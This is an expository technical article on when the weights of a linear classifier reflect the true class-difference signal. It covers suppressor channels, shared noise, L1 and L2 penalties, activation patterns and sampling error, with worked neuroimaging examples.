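# When the weights of a linear classifier show the true signal: signal strength, sparsity and noise

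## Weight maps and the signal they are compared with

A linear classifier is a statistical model that sorts observations into two classes. It multiplies each measured feature by a number called its weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. Brain researchers use linear classifiers to tell from a recording which of two pictures a person was looking at, banks use them to predict which borrowers will default, and AI researchers use them to read properties of a text from a language model's internal activations. Each feature has one weight, so a researcher can make a weight map by displaying the weights where the features belong, for example on an image of the brain. *Assessing and tuning brain decoders* (Varoquaux, Raamana and colleagues, 2016) describes such maps as the usual visual output of brain classification studies.

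A weight map does not always show where the two conditions differ. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, call the belief that it does a widespread misconception. They give the example of a surgeon who uses classifier weights to decide where to cut, and who could remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue. Some weight maps do match the difference in the data closely, and the match depends on the strength of the signal, the number of features that carry it, the noise that features share, the amount of data and the choice of classifier.

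### A classifier with three features

In an invented example, a scanner records the activity of three voxels, small cubes of brain tissue, while a person looks at a face or a house. The classifier has the weights 2, −1 and 0 and outputs "face" when the score is above 1.5. A recording with activity 1.8, 0.4 and 2.0 gets the score 2 × 1.8 − 1 × 0.4 + 0 × 2.0 = 3.2, so the output is "face". Doubling both the weights and the threshold would not change any decision. Because only the direction of the weight vector matters, *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Brain Decoding* (Kia, 2016) rescales every map to length one.

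This map appears to show that faces raise activity in voxel 1, lower it in voxel 2 and have no effect on voxel 3. Checking this interpretation requires a model of the data, and the standard one assumes that the features in each class follow a normal distribution around that class's mean. The difference signal δ is the mean of one class minus the mean of the other. Both classes have the same noise covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variance of each feature within a class and the covariances between features.

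Suppose that faces raise voxel 1 by 1.5 and voxel 3 by 1.2 and have no effect on voxel 2, so δ = (1.5, 0, 1.2). The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every voxel. Its correlation is 0.5 between voxels 1 and 2, 0.8 between voxels 1 and 3, and 0.4 between voxels 2 and 3. The best weights for these data are 2, −1 and 0. Someone who read these weights as a map of the signal would wrongly conclude that faces affect voxel 2 and don't affect voxel 3.

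The best weights follow from comparing how probable a recording x is under each class. The logarithm of the ratio of the two normal densities measures how strongly x favors "face". Because both classes have the same Σ, the quadratic terms cancel, and what remains is the weighted sum xᵀΣ⁻¹δ plus a constant. The ideal weights are therefore

w = Σ⁻¹δ.

Multiplying back confirms it for the example. Σw has the entries 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, then 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, then 2 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.2, which is δ again. (Activation patterns, a correction that comes up with the two-channel case, rest on this multiplication.)

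The accuracy of the best classifier depends on the total separation, δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, which is 3 here. If both classes are equally common, the accuracy is Φ(½√3), or 81 percent, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Removing voxel 2 lowers the separation to 2.25 and the accuracy to 77 percent, while removing voxel 3 changes neither. The weights are therefore right for classification, but they point along δ only if multiplying δ by Σ rescales it without changing its direction. Independent noise of equal size in every feature meets that condition. With independent noise of unequal size, each weight is δ_j/σ_j², where σ_j is the noise standard deviation of feature j, so the map marks the right features but distorts the relative sizes of their signals. According to Haufe and colleagues, channels in real brain data are hardly ever uncorrelated.

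### How classifiers and penalties set the weights

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1936, assumes the two-class model, estimates the class means and the covariance matrix from training data, and inserts them into Σ⁻¹δ. If the model holds and the estimates are exact, no other classifier makes fewer errors. But with more features than observations, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. *Sparse linear discriminant analysis by thresholding for high dimensional data* (2011) proves that even when Σ⁻¹ is known exactly, LDA can do as badly as possible in the limit of many features, because the estimated means also contain errors.

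Logistic regression models the log-odds of a class, log(p/(1 − p)), as a weighted sum of the features, without modeling the features themselves. It chooses the weights that make the observed labels most probable. When the data follow the two-class model, the true log-odds are a weighted sum with coefficients Σ⁻¹δ, so with enough data logistic regression gives the same weights as LDA.

The support vector machine (SVM) fits a boundary with a wide margin on both sides. As Varoquaux and colleagues explain, it differs from penalized logistic regression only in the loss, the amount that each training observation adds to the quantity being minimized. The SVM's hinge loss is zero for observations safely on the correct side of the boundary and grows linearly for the rest, so only observations near the boundary or on the wrong side of it affect the weights. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so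 every observation affects the weights, though some have very little effect. In the two-class model, with equally common classes and unlimited data, minimizing the hinge loss alone also gives the direction Σ⁻¹δ, because once the features are rescaled so that the noise is equal in all directions, only δ distinguishes one direction from another. All three classifiers therefore have the same target, and differences between their maps come from limited data, a violated assumption or a penalty.

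A penalty is an extra cost on large weights. With more features than observations, many weight vectors fit the training data equally well, and the penalty selects among them. The L2 penalty adds up the squared weights. It shrinks all of them and tends to divide weight among features that carry the same information. For LDA, Haufe and colleagues give the penalized weights as (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, where λ is the strength of the penalty and I the identity matrix. As λ grows, λI swamps Σ and the map turns toward δ. A penalty of λ = 1 already does much of this in the three-voxel example:

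| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference signal δ | 1.5 | 0 | 1.2 | |
| Ideal LDA weights | 2 | −1 | 0 | 81% |
| LDA weights with L2 penalty, λ = 1 | 0.66 | −0.24 | 0.39 | 79% |

The penalized classifier is slightly less accurate, but its map is much better. Researchers often choose the penalty by cross-validation, which measures predictive accuracy on held-out data, and here that would favor no penalty and the worse map. The calculation assumes that δ and Σ are known exactly. With real data, a strong L2 penalty turns the map toward the estimated difference, which includes sampling error, and the effect can be hard to see. When Varoquaux and colleagues varied the L2 penalty of an SVM on recordings of people viewing faces and houses, the maps looked almost the same.

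The L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2019) gives the example of two voxels that carry the same signal. Least squares and the L2 penalty give weight to both, while the L1 penalty may keep only one, chosen arbitrarily. Neighboring voxels in a real brain respond similarly, so an L1 map can omit voxels that carry signal, and the omitted voxels can change from one sample to the next. Averaging the maps from several splits of the data reduces this instability.

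### Scoring a map

Cosine similarity compares whole maps by dividing the sum of the products w_jδ_j by the lengths of the two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way. In the example, the ideal LDA weights have a cosine similarity of 0.70 with δ, and the penalized weights have 0.94. Kia notes that for unrelated directions in p dimensions the value scatters around 0 with variance 1/p. With 10,000 features the standard deviation is 0.01, so a similarity of 0.05 is far above chance even though the map is very poor. Kia also measures map quality by mean cosine similarity, but uses the ideal weights as the reference. The unpenalized map above would then have a similarity of 1, despite its errors about voxels 2 and 3.

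The alternative is to count correct and incorrect marks. This first requires a rule for which features count as marked, such as those with a nonzero weight or a weight above some cutoff. A marked feature is a true positive if it has a real difference and a false positive if it doesn't. The ideal weights in the example produce one true positive (voxel 1), one false positive (voxel 2) and one miss (voxel 3). Voxel 2 is a suppressor, a feature that is unrelated to the class but receives weight because it helps cancel noise in another feature.

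The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of a feature is |δ_j|/σ_j, the size of its difference in units of its noise. When the noise is independent across features, the total separation is the sum of the squared SNRs. One feature with an SNR of 3 therefore gives a separation of 9 and an accuracy of 93 percent, and so do 900 features with an SNR of 0.1 each. Other studies define SNR for the outcome instead of the features. In *Predicting Responses from Weighted Networks with Node Covariates* (2022), it is the variance of the weighted sum divided by the variance of the noise in the response, so an SNR of 2 there is not comparable to an SNR of 2 for a voxel.

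A sparse signal is a δ with few nonzero entries, and a distributed signal has many. Sparse weights are something else, a property of the fitted classifier, and neither implies the other. The relation is explicit in *Optimal Feature Selection in High-Dimensional Discriminant Analysis* (2013). Let T be the features with nonzero ideal weights and N the rest. The differences in N are then

δ_N = Σ_NT Σ_TT⁻¹ δ_T,

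where the subscripts pick out the matching blocks of Σ. These differences vanish if the noise in N is independent of the noise in T, and in general they do not. Voxel 3 is such a case: 0.8 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.2. In the other direction, a single nonzero entry in δ can spread over many weights through Σ⁻¹. *Small-sample Brain Mapping* (2012) passes over this gap when it argues that few brain regions are active in a given task and that the linear model is therefore sparse. Few active regions make δ sparse. Whether the weights are sparse too depends on the noise.

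### Two truths

Whether δ is the right standard for a weight map depends on the order of events in the experiment. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) separates experiments in which a stimulus precedes the brain activity from those in which brain activity precedes a response, such as a movement. A researcher who assigns stimuli at random can conclude that the stimulus affects any voxel whose activity differs between stimuli. In that case the class produces the features, so the map should be compared with δ.

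The three voxels could come from such an experiment if a face raises the activity of voxel 1 by 1.5, and voxel 1 also receives input from voxel 2 and passes on 0.8 of its activity to voxel 3. These links can generate exactly the differences and correlations given above. Weichwald and colleagues use the same two arrangements as counterexamples. A voxel that influences an affected voxel, as voxel 2 does, can help a decoder even though the stimulus doesn't affect it. A voxel further down the chain, like voxel 3, can be affected by the stimulus even if a decoder doesn't need it. From the second arrangement, they conclude that if a voxel differs between stimuli but adds nothing to decoding, the stimulus affects it only indirectly, through other recorded voxels.

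In the reverse case, the activity of the three voxels comes first. The person then presses one of two buttons, and the log-odds of the choice follow the weights 2, −1 and 0. The features now produce the outcome, and the truth is the set of coefficients that generate it. *ECKO* (2019), a paper on statistical inference for brain maps, uses this definition. It writes the outcome as y = f(Xw*) plus noise and counts a feature as relevant if its coefficient in w* is not zero. By this standard the weight map is correct and voxel 2 is a true positive. The map δ would be misleading because it shows a difference in voxel 3, whose weight is 0.

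Both stories can produce the same joint distribution of activity and labels. (In the button story, voxel 2 shows no difference only because its negative coefficient exactly offsets its correlation with voxel 1.) Researchers therefore have to use the order of events in the experiment to decide which truth applies, and published work does not always do this. *Small-sample Brain Mapping* applies the truth for outcomes to an experiment with stimuli, because it defines active regions as the nonzero coefficients of a model that predicts the stimulus from brain images. Even when a response follows brain activity, a voxel that helps predict the response may not be a cause of it. Weichwald and colleagues point out that an unrecorded process may drive both, so the coefficients are a secure truth mainly in simulations, where the researcher has set them.

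### What the classifier computes and where the data differ

The weights and the scales of the features are also enough to tell what the classifier computes, and for this purpose the weights are correct even when they differ from the true signal. The scales matter because recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies its weight by a thousand without changing any decision. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that the interventional Shapley value, a common measure of a feature's contribution to a linear model's score for a single case, equals the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its mean.

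They tested when these contributions are the right thing to report. In a logistic regression that predicted loan defaults, they reset each applicant's most important features to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked features by contribution than by a measure that spreads credit over correlated features. A rejected applicant wants to know about the bank's model, and the weights describe that model fully.

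The result reversed when the question was about the world. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of gene activity in leukemia patients to simulate a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a linear model with an L1 penalty and ranked the genes. The measure that spreads credit over correlated genes recovered more of the 40 than the contributions computed from the weights. Adding an L2 penalty also helped, because the model then spread weight over correlated genes. A biologist doesn't care which of several correlated genes one fitted model happened to keep. The cases that follow use weight maps as a biologist would, as evidence about the data.

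## Two channels, one of which carries only noise

The smallest weight map that can misrepresent the signal has two channels, only one of which responds to the class. Suppose there is unlimited data, so that δ and Σ are known exactly. Every error in the map then comes from noise the channels share, and can be calculated by hand. Limited data would add other errors, even if the noise were independent.

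### How a silent channel gets weight

Haufe and colleagues start with a recording in which channel 1 picks up the signal plus a strong heartbeat, and channel 2 picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 leaves only the signal, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The two channels look equally important on a map of the weights, although channel 2 contains no signal. We can conclude from the two nonzero weights only that at least one of the channels carries the signal.

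The features can also be moments in time. A classifier that distinguishes the response to a stimulus from resting activity may give large weights to the activity just before and just after the stimulus, because the difference between them is informative. Someone who took these weights as a map of the signal would conclude that the brain responded before the stimulus appeared.

Their numerical example is less intuitive. The class means in channel 1 are 1.5 and −1.5, and both class means in channel 2 are 0, so δ = (3, 0). The noise covariance matrix is

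Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15],

which corresponds to a correlation of −0.77. Its determinant is 0.063, and Σ⁻¹δ = (3/0.063) × (0.15, 0.30), or about (7.1, 14.3). The weights are therefore proportional to (1, 2). The silent channel gets twice the weight of the channel with the signal, and the cosine similarity between the map and δ is 1/√5 = 0.45.

The weight of 2 on channel 2 depends only on how well that channel cancels noise. If channel 1 has weight 1 and channel 2 has weight v, the mean score differs by 3 between the classes whatever v is, because channel 2 has the same mean in both. The noise variance of the score is 1.02 − 0.60v + 0.15v². It falls from 1.02 at v = 0 to a minimum of 0.42 at v = 2, which raises the accuracy from 93 to 99 percent.

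Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give the general formula for two channels of which the second is silent:

w₂/w₁ = −c·s₁/s₂.

Here c is the noise correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the noise standard deviations. The ratio has no upper limit, and it grows when the channel without signal has little noise compared with the other one. Haufe's numbers would arise, for instance, if a disturbance with variance 1 reached channel 1 at full strength and channel 2 at −0.3 times that strength, with a little independent noise in each channel (variances 0.02 and 0.06). With a weight of 1 on channel 1, cancelling the disturbance would take a weight of 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 on channel 2. That would also amplify channel 2's independent noise, so the best weight is 2. The weight is large mainly because channel 2 picks up the disturbance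 only weakly.

Channel 2 has no relation to the class, so it is informative only together with channel 1. Suppose channel 1 reads high in the heartbeat example. If channel 2 is also high, the heartbeat explains the reading in channel 1, but if channel 2 is low, the signal is the more likely explanation. *cc-Shapley* (2026) bases its definition of a suppressor on this effect. Channel 1 is a collider, a variable that both the class and the noise influence, and two unrelated causes become related once their common effect is known. The idea of a suppressor dates back to work by Horst and others in 1941, and according to *cc-Shapley* the definitions since then partly contradict each other.

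The weight on channel 2 is correct for classification and misleads only if it is read as evidence that the classes differ in that channel. *Covariance-Enhanced Discriminant Analysis* uses a similar two-feature example to argue that a variable selection method should keep a feature whose class means are equal. Mai, Zou and Yuan (2012), in *A direct approach to sparse discriminant analysis in ultra-high dimensions*, warn that methods that ignore correlations can select misleading features and classify worse.

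More elaborate measures of importance often have the same problem. Wilming and colleagues calculated a range of them for the two-channel case. Permutation importance, which measures how much the error grows when a feature's values are shuffled among the observations, is above zero for the noise-only channel whenever the noise is correlated. So are LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single prediction, and the usual version of Shapley values. The measures that gave the noise-only channel exactly zero, including the activation pattern, all use the statistics of the data.

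### Stronger signals and cleaner recordings

A stronger signal does not improve this map. If δ becomes cδ, the ideal weights become Σ⁻¹(cδ) = cΣ⁻¹δ, which point in the same direction. In Haufe's example, the best classifier is right 59 percent of the time with a tenth of the signal and almost never wrong with ten times the signal, but the cosine similarity between the weights and the signal is 0.45 in both cases. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate map when the channels share noise.

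The noise does affect the map, but not always in the expected direction. Take an invented pair of channels:

- channel 1 = signal + shared noise + own noise
- channel 2 = shared noise + own noise

The shared noise has variance 1, and the own noise, which is independent in the two channels, has variance τ². Both channels then have noise variance 1 + τ² and their covariance is 1. The general formula gives

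w₂/w₁ = −1/(1 + τ²).

The accuracies below are for a difference of 2 between the class means in channel 1.

| Own noise τ² | Weights (channel 1, channel 2) | Cosine with δ | Accuracy, both channels | Accuracy, channel 1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1, −0.09 | 0.996 | 62% | 62% |
| 1 | 1, −0.50 | 0.894 | 79% | 76% |
| 0.1 | 1, −0.91 | 0.740 | 99% | 83% |

As each channel's own noise decreases, the classifier becomes more accurate, but its weights become a worse map of the signal. When this noise is large, channel 2 is a poor record of the disturbance in channel 1, so subtracting it barely helps. When it is small, channel 2 records the disturbance well and gets almost as much weight as channel 1. As τ² approaches zero, the weights approach 1 and −1, as in the heartbeat example, and their cosine similarity with the true signal approaches 0.71.

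This holds only for channel 2's own noise. Reducing the shared noise, for example with better shielding against the disturbance, improves both the accuracy and the map. A better sensor on channel 1 raises the accuracy but doesn't change the direction of the weights, because the ratio of the weights is minus the covariance divided by the variance of channel 2.

If channel 2 carries a little signal, the map can be wrong in other ways. Let τ² be 1 and let channel 2 contain a fraction ε of the signal in channel 1. The weights are then proportional to (2 − ε, 2ε − 1). At ε = 0.5, channel 2 has a weight of exactly zero, although it has half the signal of channel 1. At ε = 0.25, its weight is negative although its signal is positive. The weights match only at ε = 1, where both channels carry the same signal. Haufe and colleagues point out that both errors, zero weights on channels with signal and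 weights of the wrong sign, can also occur on a larger scale.

### Spreading the signal over 38 channels

Since the map was right when both channels carried the signal equally, one might expect it to improve steadily as a signal spreads over more channels. It doesn't. Take 38 invented channels, each with noise variance 1 and every pair correlated at 0.3, and put a class difference of 0.5 in k of them. The inverse of this covariance matrix has a simple form, and up to a common factor the weights are

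- 1 − 0.0248k for a channel with signal
- −0.0248k for a silent channel

The number 0.0248 is 0.3/12.1, where 12.1 = 0.7 + 38 × 0.3.

| Channels with signal (k) | Weight of a silent channel, if an active one has 1 | Cosine with δ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.05 | 0.98 | 66% |
| 19 | −0.89 | 0.75 | 83% |
| 36 | −8.3 | 0.45 | 72% |
| 38 | (none) | 1 | 67% |

When two channels carry the signal, the map is nearly perfect. The 36 silent channels all have nonzero weights, but these are small because the noise cancellation is spread across so many channels. The map is worst with 36 active channels and perfect with all 38.

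At k = 36 the two silent channels have by far the largest weights in absolute value, so a researcher who marked the two largest would pick exactly the channels without signal. Adding up the active channels collects a lot of signal, but also the shared noise, which doesn't average out because it is the same in every channel. Only the silent channels measure this noise without the signal, so all of the cancellation comes from subtracting them. The active weights sum to 3.9 and the silent ones to −1.8, which removes a little under half of the shared noise. Removing more would add too much of the silent channels' own noise.

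At k = 38 no channel measures the noise alone, so the classifier can't cancel any noise and can at best average the channels. Accuracy therefore drops to 67 percent, barely more than with two active channels, while the map becomes exact.

### The exact condition for a correct map

The map at k = 38 is perfect because it meets the condition from the three-voxel example: multiplying δ by Σ only rescales it. The weights Σ⁻¹δ equal cδ, for some number c, if and only if

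Σδ = (1/c)δ.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. The ideal weight map is therefore correct exactly when the difference signal is an eigenvector of the noise covariance. For two channels with equal variance and any nonzero correlation, the eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The map is therefore correct if the signal has equal size in both channels, with the same or opposite sign, but not if the signal is in only one channel.

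For the 38 channels, the vector of all ones is an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue 12.1, and every vector whose entries sum to zero is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.7. Any other δ is the sum of one vector of each kind, and Σ⁻¹ divides the first by 12.1 and the second by 0.7. At k = 36 the first part makes up 95 percent of the squared length of δ, but after the division the weight map shows mostly the second part, which is small and positive in the active channels and large and negative in the two silent ones. In general, a weight map shows δ with its components in the noisiest directions reduced the most, so it can be nearly right without meeting the condition if most of δ lies in directions with similar noise, as it does at k = 2.

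Haufe and colleagues state a different condition, that weights can be interpreted directly only if the channels in the observed data are uncorrelated. Taken literally, this is too strict, since the 38 channels are all correlated and the map at k = 38 is exact. It is also slightly too lenient, because uncorrelated channels with unequal noise give the wrong relative sizes. But it is nearly right as a rule for a researcher who has only the map. Such a researcher usually doesn't know δ, and the weights are proportional to δ for every possible δ only if the noise is uncorrelated and equally large in all channels. The eigenvector condition explains why particular maps are accurate even when they break this rule.

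Whitening, a transformation that makes the channels uncorrelated, does not solve this problem. If the silent channel's noise has correlation 0.8 with the active channel's noise, and the variances are equal, the weight ratio is −0.8. After symmetric whitening, which multiplies the data by Σ^(−1/2), the ratio is −0.5. The new channel 2 contains part of the old channel 1, so the classes do differ in it, and the map is correct for the new channels but not for the old ones. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) analyzed several such transformations on this kind of two-channel data and found that only partial regression removed the suppressor's influence.

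The condition also describes when noise cancellation is useless. Let u be δ scaled to length one. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), a paper on the internal features of AI models, proves that the product (uᵀΣu)(uᵀΣ⁻¹u) is never below 1 and equals 1 only if u is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix. In the two-class model, this product is the separation that the best weights achieve divided by the separation that δ would achieve as a weight vector. In Haufe's example, the separation rises from 8.8 with δ to 21.4 with the best weights, so the product is 1.02 × 2.38 = 2.43. If the best classifier beats one that uses the true signal as its weights, the best classifier's map must differ from the true signal.

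The same condition appears in other statistical problems. In 1968, William Kruskal showed when ordinary least squares gives the same estimates as generalized least squares, which accounts for correlated errors. *Parameter-free conditions for equality of general ridge estimators under spatial error models* (2026) restates his result as a requirement that multiplying the predictors by the error covariance gives vectors that stay in the space the predictors span. With a single predictor, this is the eigenvector condition. *Large-Sample Properties of Blind Estimation of the Linear Discriminant Using Projection Pursuit* (2021) derives it for principal component analysis, which looks for the direction of greatest variance in unlabeled data. That direction can match the LDA weights only if the mean difference is an eigenvector of Σ.

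If two voxels with noise variance 1 respond in opposite ways and their noise has correlation ρ, the weights are (1, −1)/(1 − ρ). They point in the right direction and grow with the correlation, because subtracting one voxel from the other cancels noise and keeps both signals. *Noise correlations in the human brain and their impact on pattern classification* (2017) measured how strongly the noise in face-selective voxels correlated with that in scene-selective voxels while 17 people rested. As this predicts, the voxels with higher correlations got higher weights in a classifier for faces (p = 0.001). But the average rank correlation between noise correlation and weight was only 0.045, so this kind of shared noise explains very little of the variation in weights between voxels.

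### What a strong L2 penalty does

The L2 penalty replaces Σ with Σ + λI, which has the same effect on the weights as adding independent noise of variance λ to every channel. For Haufe's example, the weights become proportional to (0.15 + λ, 0.30). At λ = 0.15, the two channels have equal weights. At λ = 1, the noise-only channel has 0.26 times the weight of channel 1, the cosine similarity with the true signal is 0.97, and the accuracy is 95 percent. At λ = 10, the cosine similarity is above 0.999, and the accuracy falls to 93 percent, the same as with channel 1 alone.

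In the pair of channels with shared noise, the ratio of the weights becomes −1/(1 + τ² + λ). A penalty of λ = 9.9 on the clean recording (τ² = 0.1) therefore produces exactly the same map as the noisy recording (τ² = 10), with a cosine similarity of 0.996 to the true signal. The penalty lowers accuracy on the clean recording from 99 to 85 percent, but this is still far above the 62 percent of the noisy recording because the penalty changes only the weights and leaves the data clean.

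The λ needed depends on the largest eigenvalue of Σ. With 36 active channels out of 38, where that eigenvalue is 12.1, λ = 1 raises the cosine similarity only from 0.45 to 0.67, and λ = 10 raises it to 0.98. In a tutorial on classifying single brain responses, Blankertz, Lemm and colleagues describe the same continuum for LDA. Regularization moves the weights between a filter that cancels brain activity unrelated to the task and the plain difference between the two responses.

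This partly conflicts with Haufe and colleagues' conclusion that regularization does not make weights easier to interpret. They argue that a penalty on the weights imposes no known structure on the signal, and that sparse weights may extract a signal present in many channels. Their argument is sound for the L1 penalty but does not cover a strong L2 penalty with ample data, as their formula for penalized LDA shows. When λ is very large, though, the weights are the difference between the class means, which a researcher can compute without a classifier.

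### Turning weights into an activation pattern

Haufe and colleagues propose to leave the classifier as it is and convert its weights. Let s = wᵀx be the classifier's output, with all variables centered at zero. They look for a vector a that describes how this output appears in each channel:

x = a·s + ε,

where the remainder ε must be uncorrelated with s. Multiplying both sides by s and averaging over the observations removes the remainder and leaves Cov(x, s) = a·Var(s). Because s = wᵀx, the covariance on the left is Σₓw, where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of all the data, both classes together. Therefore

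a = Σₓw / Var(s), or a ∝ Σₓw.

This is the activation pattern, and the derivation shows that it is unique. Regressing each channel separately on the classifier's output gives the same pattern.

The matrix Σₓ contains the noise and the difference between the classes. If the classes are equally common, Σₓ = Σ + ¼δδᵀ. In Haufe's example this adds 9/4 = 2.25 to the variance of channel 1:

Σₓ = [3.27, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15].

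Multiplying by the weights (1, 2) gives 3.27 − 0.60 = 2.67 for channel 1 and −0.30 + 0.30 = 0 for channel 2. Dividing by the variance of the output, which is also 2.67, gives a = (1, 0), so the channel that carries only noise has a value of zero in the map.

The result is exact for any ideal LDA weights. Since Σw = δ, the product Σₓw is δ + ¼(δᵀw)δ, a multiple of δ. In least squares, the weights that best predict the label y are w = Σₓ⁻¹Cov(x, y), and multiplying them by Σₓ leaves Cov(x, y), the covariance of each feature with the class. LDA is a special case of least squares with suitably coded labels, so this also holds for weights that LDA estimates from a finite sample, as long as Σₓ comes from the same sample and the covariance matrix is invertible.

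For these two methods, the activation pattern shows only what an analysis of one feature at a time would also show. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that LDA improves the prediction of the class but not the interpretation of the data. Someone who wants a map of δ can subtract one class average from the other without using a classifier. The conversion is more useful when there is no label to correlate with, for example when an algorithm has separated a recording into unknown sources.

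The equivalence holds for the covariance, not the correlation, which also divides by each feature's total standard deviation. Suppose two channels both have class means of 1 and −1, with noise variance 1 in the first and 9 in the second. Both have a covariance of 1 with the class label, but their correlations are 0.71 and 0.32. The covariance better shows where the signal is. Haufe and colleagues note an exception, however, when a large artifact happens to correlate slightly with the class and has a larger covariance than a weak brain signal. The correlation also has an advantage when features come in different units. Zien, Krämer and colleagues had already proposed a similar measure in *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure* (2009). For a linear classifier with normally distributed features, it is Σₓw with each entry divided by that feature's standard deviation, so a change of units does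 not affect it.

Their measure also corrects for the arbitrary choices an L1 penalty makes between correlated features. If two features are almost perfectly correlated and the classifier keeps only the first, with weight w₁, their importances are w₁ and ρw₁, where ρ is the correlation, so the omitted feature returns to the map. But the measure can also restore a feature whose weight was correctly set to zero. If a penalty sets the weights in Haufe's example to (1, 0), the weight map is exactly right, but the activation pattern is proportional to (3.27, −0.30), which marks the channel that carries only noise.

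A strong L2 penalty can make this much worse. Haufe and colleagues show that the pattern then becomes Σₓδ, the class difference smoothed by the covariance of the data. In the example with 38 channels, two of which carry a signal, the strongly penalized weights are almost exactly δ. But their activation pattern gives each of the 36 channels without a signal 42 percent of the value of a channel with one, and its cosine similarity with δ is only 0.49. Even the unpenalized weights reached 0.98 without any correction. Haufe and colleagues warn that noise left in a classifier's output makes noise channels appear in the pattern, and they recommend checking the classifier's accuracy before interpreting the pattern. Accuracy is a weak safeguard in this example, because the strongly penalized classifier is right 62 percent of the time and the best possible one 66 percent.

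The difference between weights and pattern also matters when removing information from data. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), removing a concept's weight direction from an AI model's activations disables one detector, while removing its pattern removes the linear information about the concept. Haufe's two channels show both effects. If we project out the weight direction (1, 2), a new classifier trained on what is left still reaches 90 percent accuracy. If we project out the pattern (1, 0), only channel 2 remains, and no classifier does better than chance.

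## Many features with independent noise

When the noise is independent and equally large in every feature, unlimited data would give an exact weight map. But real studies have limited data and often thousands of features, so the map also reflects chance differences between the two samples.

The simplest classifier for such data uses the difference between the two class averages as its weights. LDA does the same if the researcher fixes the noise covariance at a multiple of the identity matrix instead of estimating it. A short formula gives how close this map of weights comes to δ.

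### How sampling error adds up

The estimated difference d is the true difference plus a sampling error, d = δ + e. With n₁ and n₂ cases in the two classes and a noise standard deviation of σ, the error in each feature has mean zero and variance σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). Over p features, the squared length of e is therefore close to p times this variance. Since e has no preferred direction, it is also nearly perpendicular to δ. This gives

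dᵀδ ≈ ‖δ‖² and ‖d‖² ≈ ‖δ‖² + pσ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

The squared cosine similarity is (dᵀδ)² divided by ‖d‖²‖δ‖², so

cos² ≈ ‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + pσ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

The accuracy follows from the cosine. If the threshold lies midway between the classes, it is Φ(½‖δ‖cos/σ).

In an invented study with 1,000 features, σ = 1, 50 cases per class and ‖δ‖² = 4, the sampling error contributes 1,000 × 0.04 = 40 to the squared length of the map, ten times as much as the signal. The cosine similarity is √(4/44) = 0.30, and it varies by only about 0.03 from one sample to the next. The classifier is right 62 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the true weights.

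| Cases per class | Cosine with δ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 | 62% |
| 200 | 0.53 | 70% |
| 500 | 0.71 | 76% |
| 2,130 | 0.90 | 82% |
| unlimited | 1 | 84% |

A stronger signal improves this map, although it did not improve the map of the two channels with shared noise. Doubling every difference raises the cosine from 0.30 to 0.53, the same gain as quadrupling the number of cases. Adding 1,000 features without signal lowers the cosine from 0.30 to 0.22, because each new feature adds sampling error.

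Accuracy also indicates how well the weights match the true signal more reliably here than it did with shared noise. For a given δ, accuracy depends on the weights only through their cosine similarity with δ, so the more accurate of two classifiers always has the higher cosine similarity. Choosing a penalty or a cutoff by cross-validation therefore tends to improve the map by this measure.

### A signal in 4 features or in 1,000

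The formula contains the length of δ but not the number of features that carry the signal. A difference of 1 in each of 4 features and a difference of 0.063 in each of 1,000 features both give ‖δ‖² = 4. In both cases, the cosine is 0.30 and the accuracy is 62 percent.

A cutoff can separate the features with signal from those without. With 50 cases per class, the sampling error of each estimated difference has a standard deviation of 0.2. Suppose a researcher keeps only the features whose estimated difference is larger than 0.74 in absolute value and sets the other weights to zero. A feature with a true difference of 1 passes with probability 0.9, because 0.74 is 1.3 standard errors below 1. A feature without signal passes only if its error exceeds 3.7 standard errors, which has a probability of about 2 in 10,000. The 996 features without signal produce about 0.2 false positives on average.

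The cutoff raises the average cosine similarity from 0.30 to about 0.92 and the accuracy to about 82 percent. Reaching this similarity without a cutoff would take more than 2,700 cases per class. With 100 cases per class and a cutoff of 0.6, the map marks exactly the right four features in about 97 percent of samples.

When the signal is spread over all 1,000 features, each difference is only a third of a standard error. A cutoff of 0.4 keeps 5.6 percent of these features, but it would also keep 4.6 percent of features with no signal at all. No other cutoff does much better, so a researcher can barely tell from the data whether a particular feature carries signal. The cutoff also makes the map worse by discarding most of the evidence. At 0.4, the cosine falls from 0.30 to 0.15.

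The same data contain some evidence that a signal exists. The squared length of d is about 44 with the signal and 40 without it, and sampling error gives it a standard deviation of about 1.8. A researcher could therefore suspect that the classes differ without knowing on which features. If the researcher also knew from theory that all 1,000 differences were equal in size and sign, equal weights would give a perfect map.

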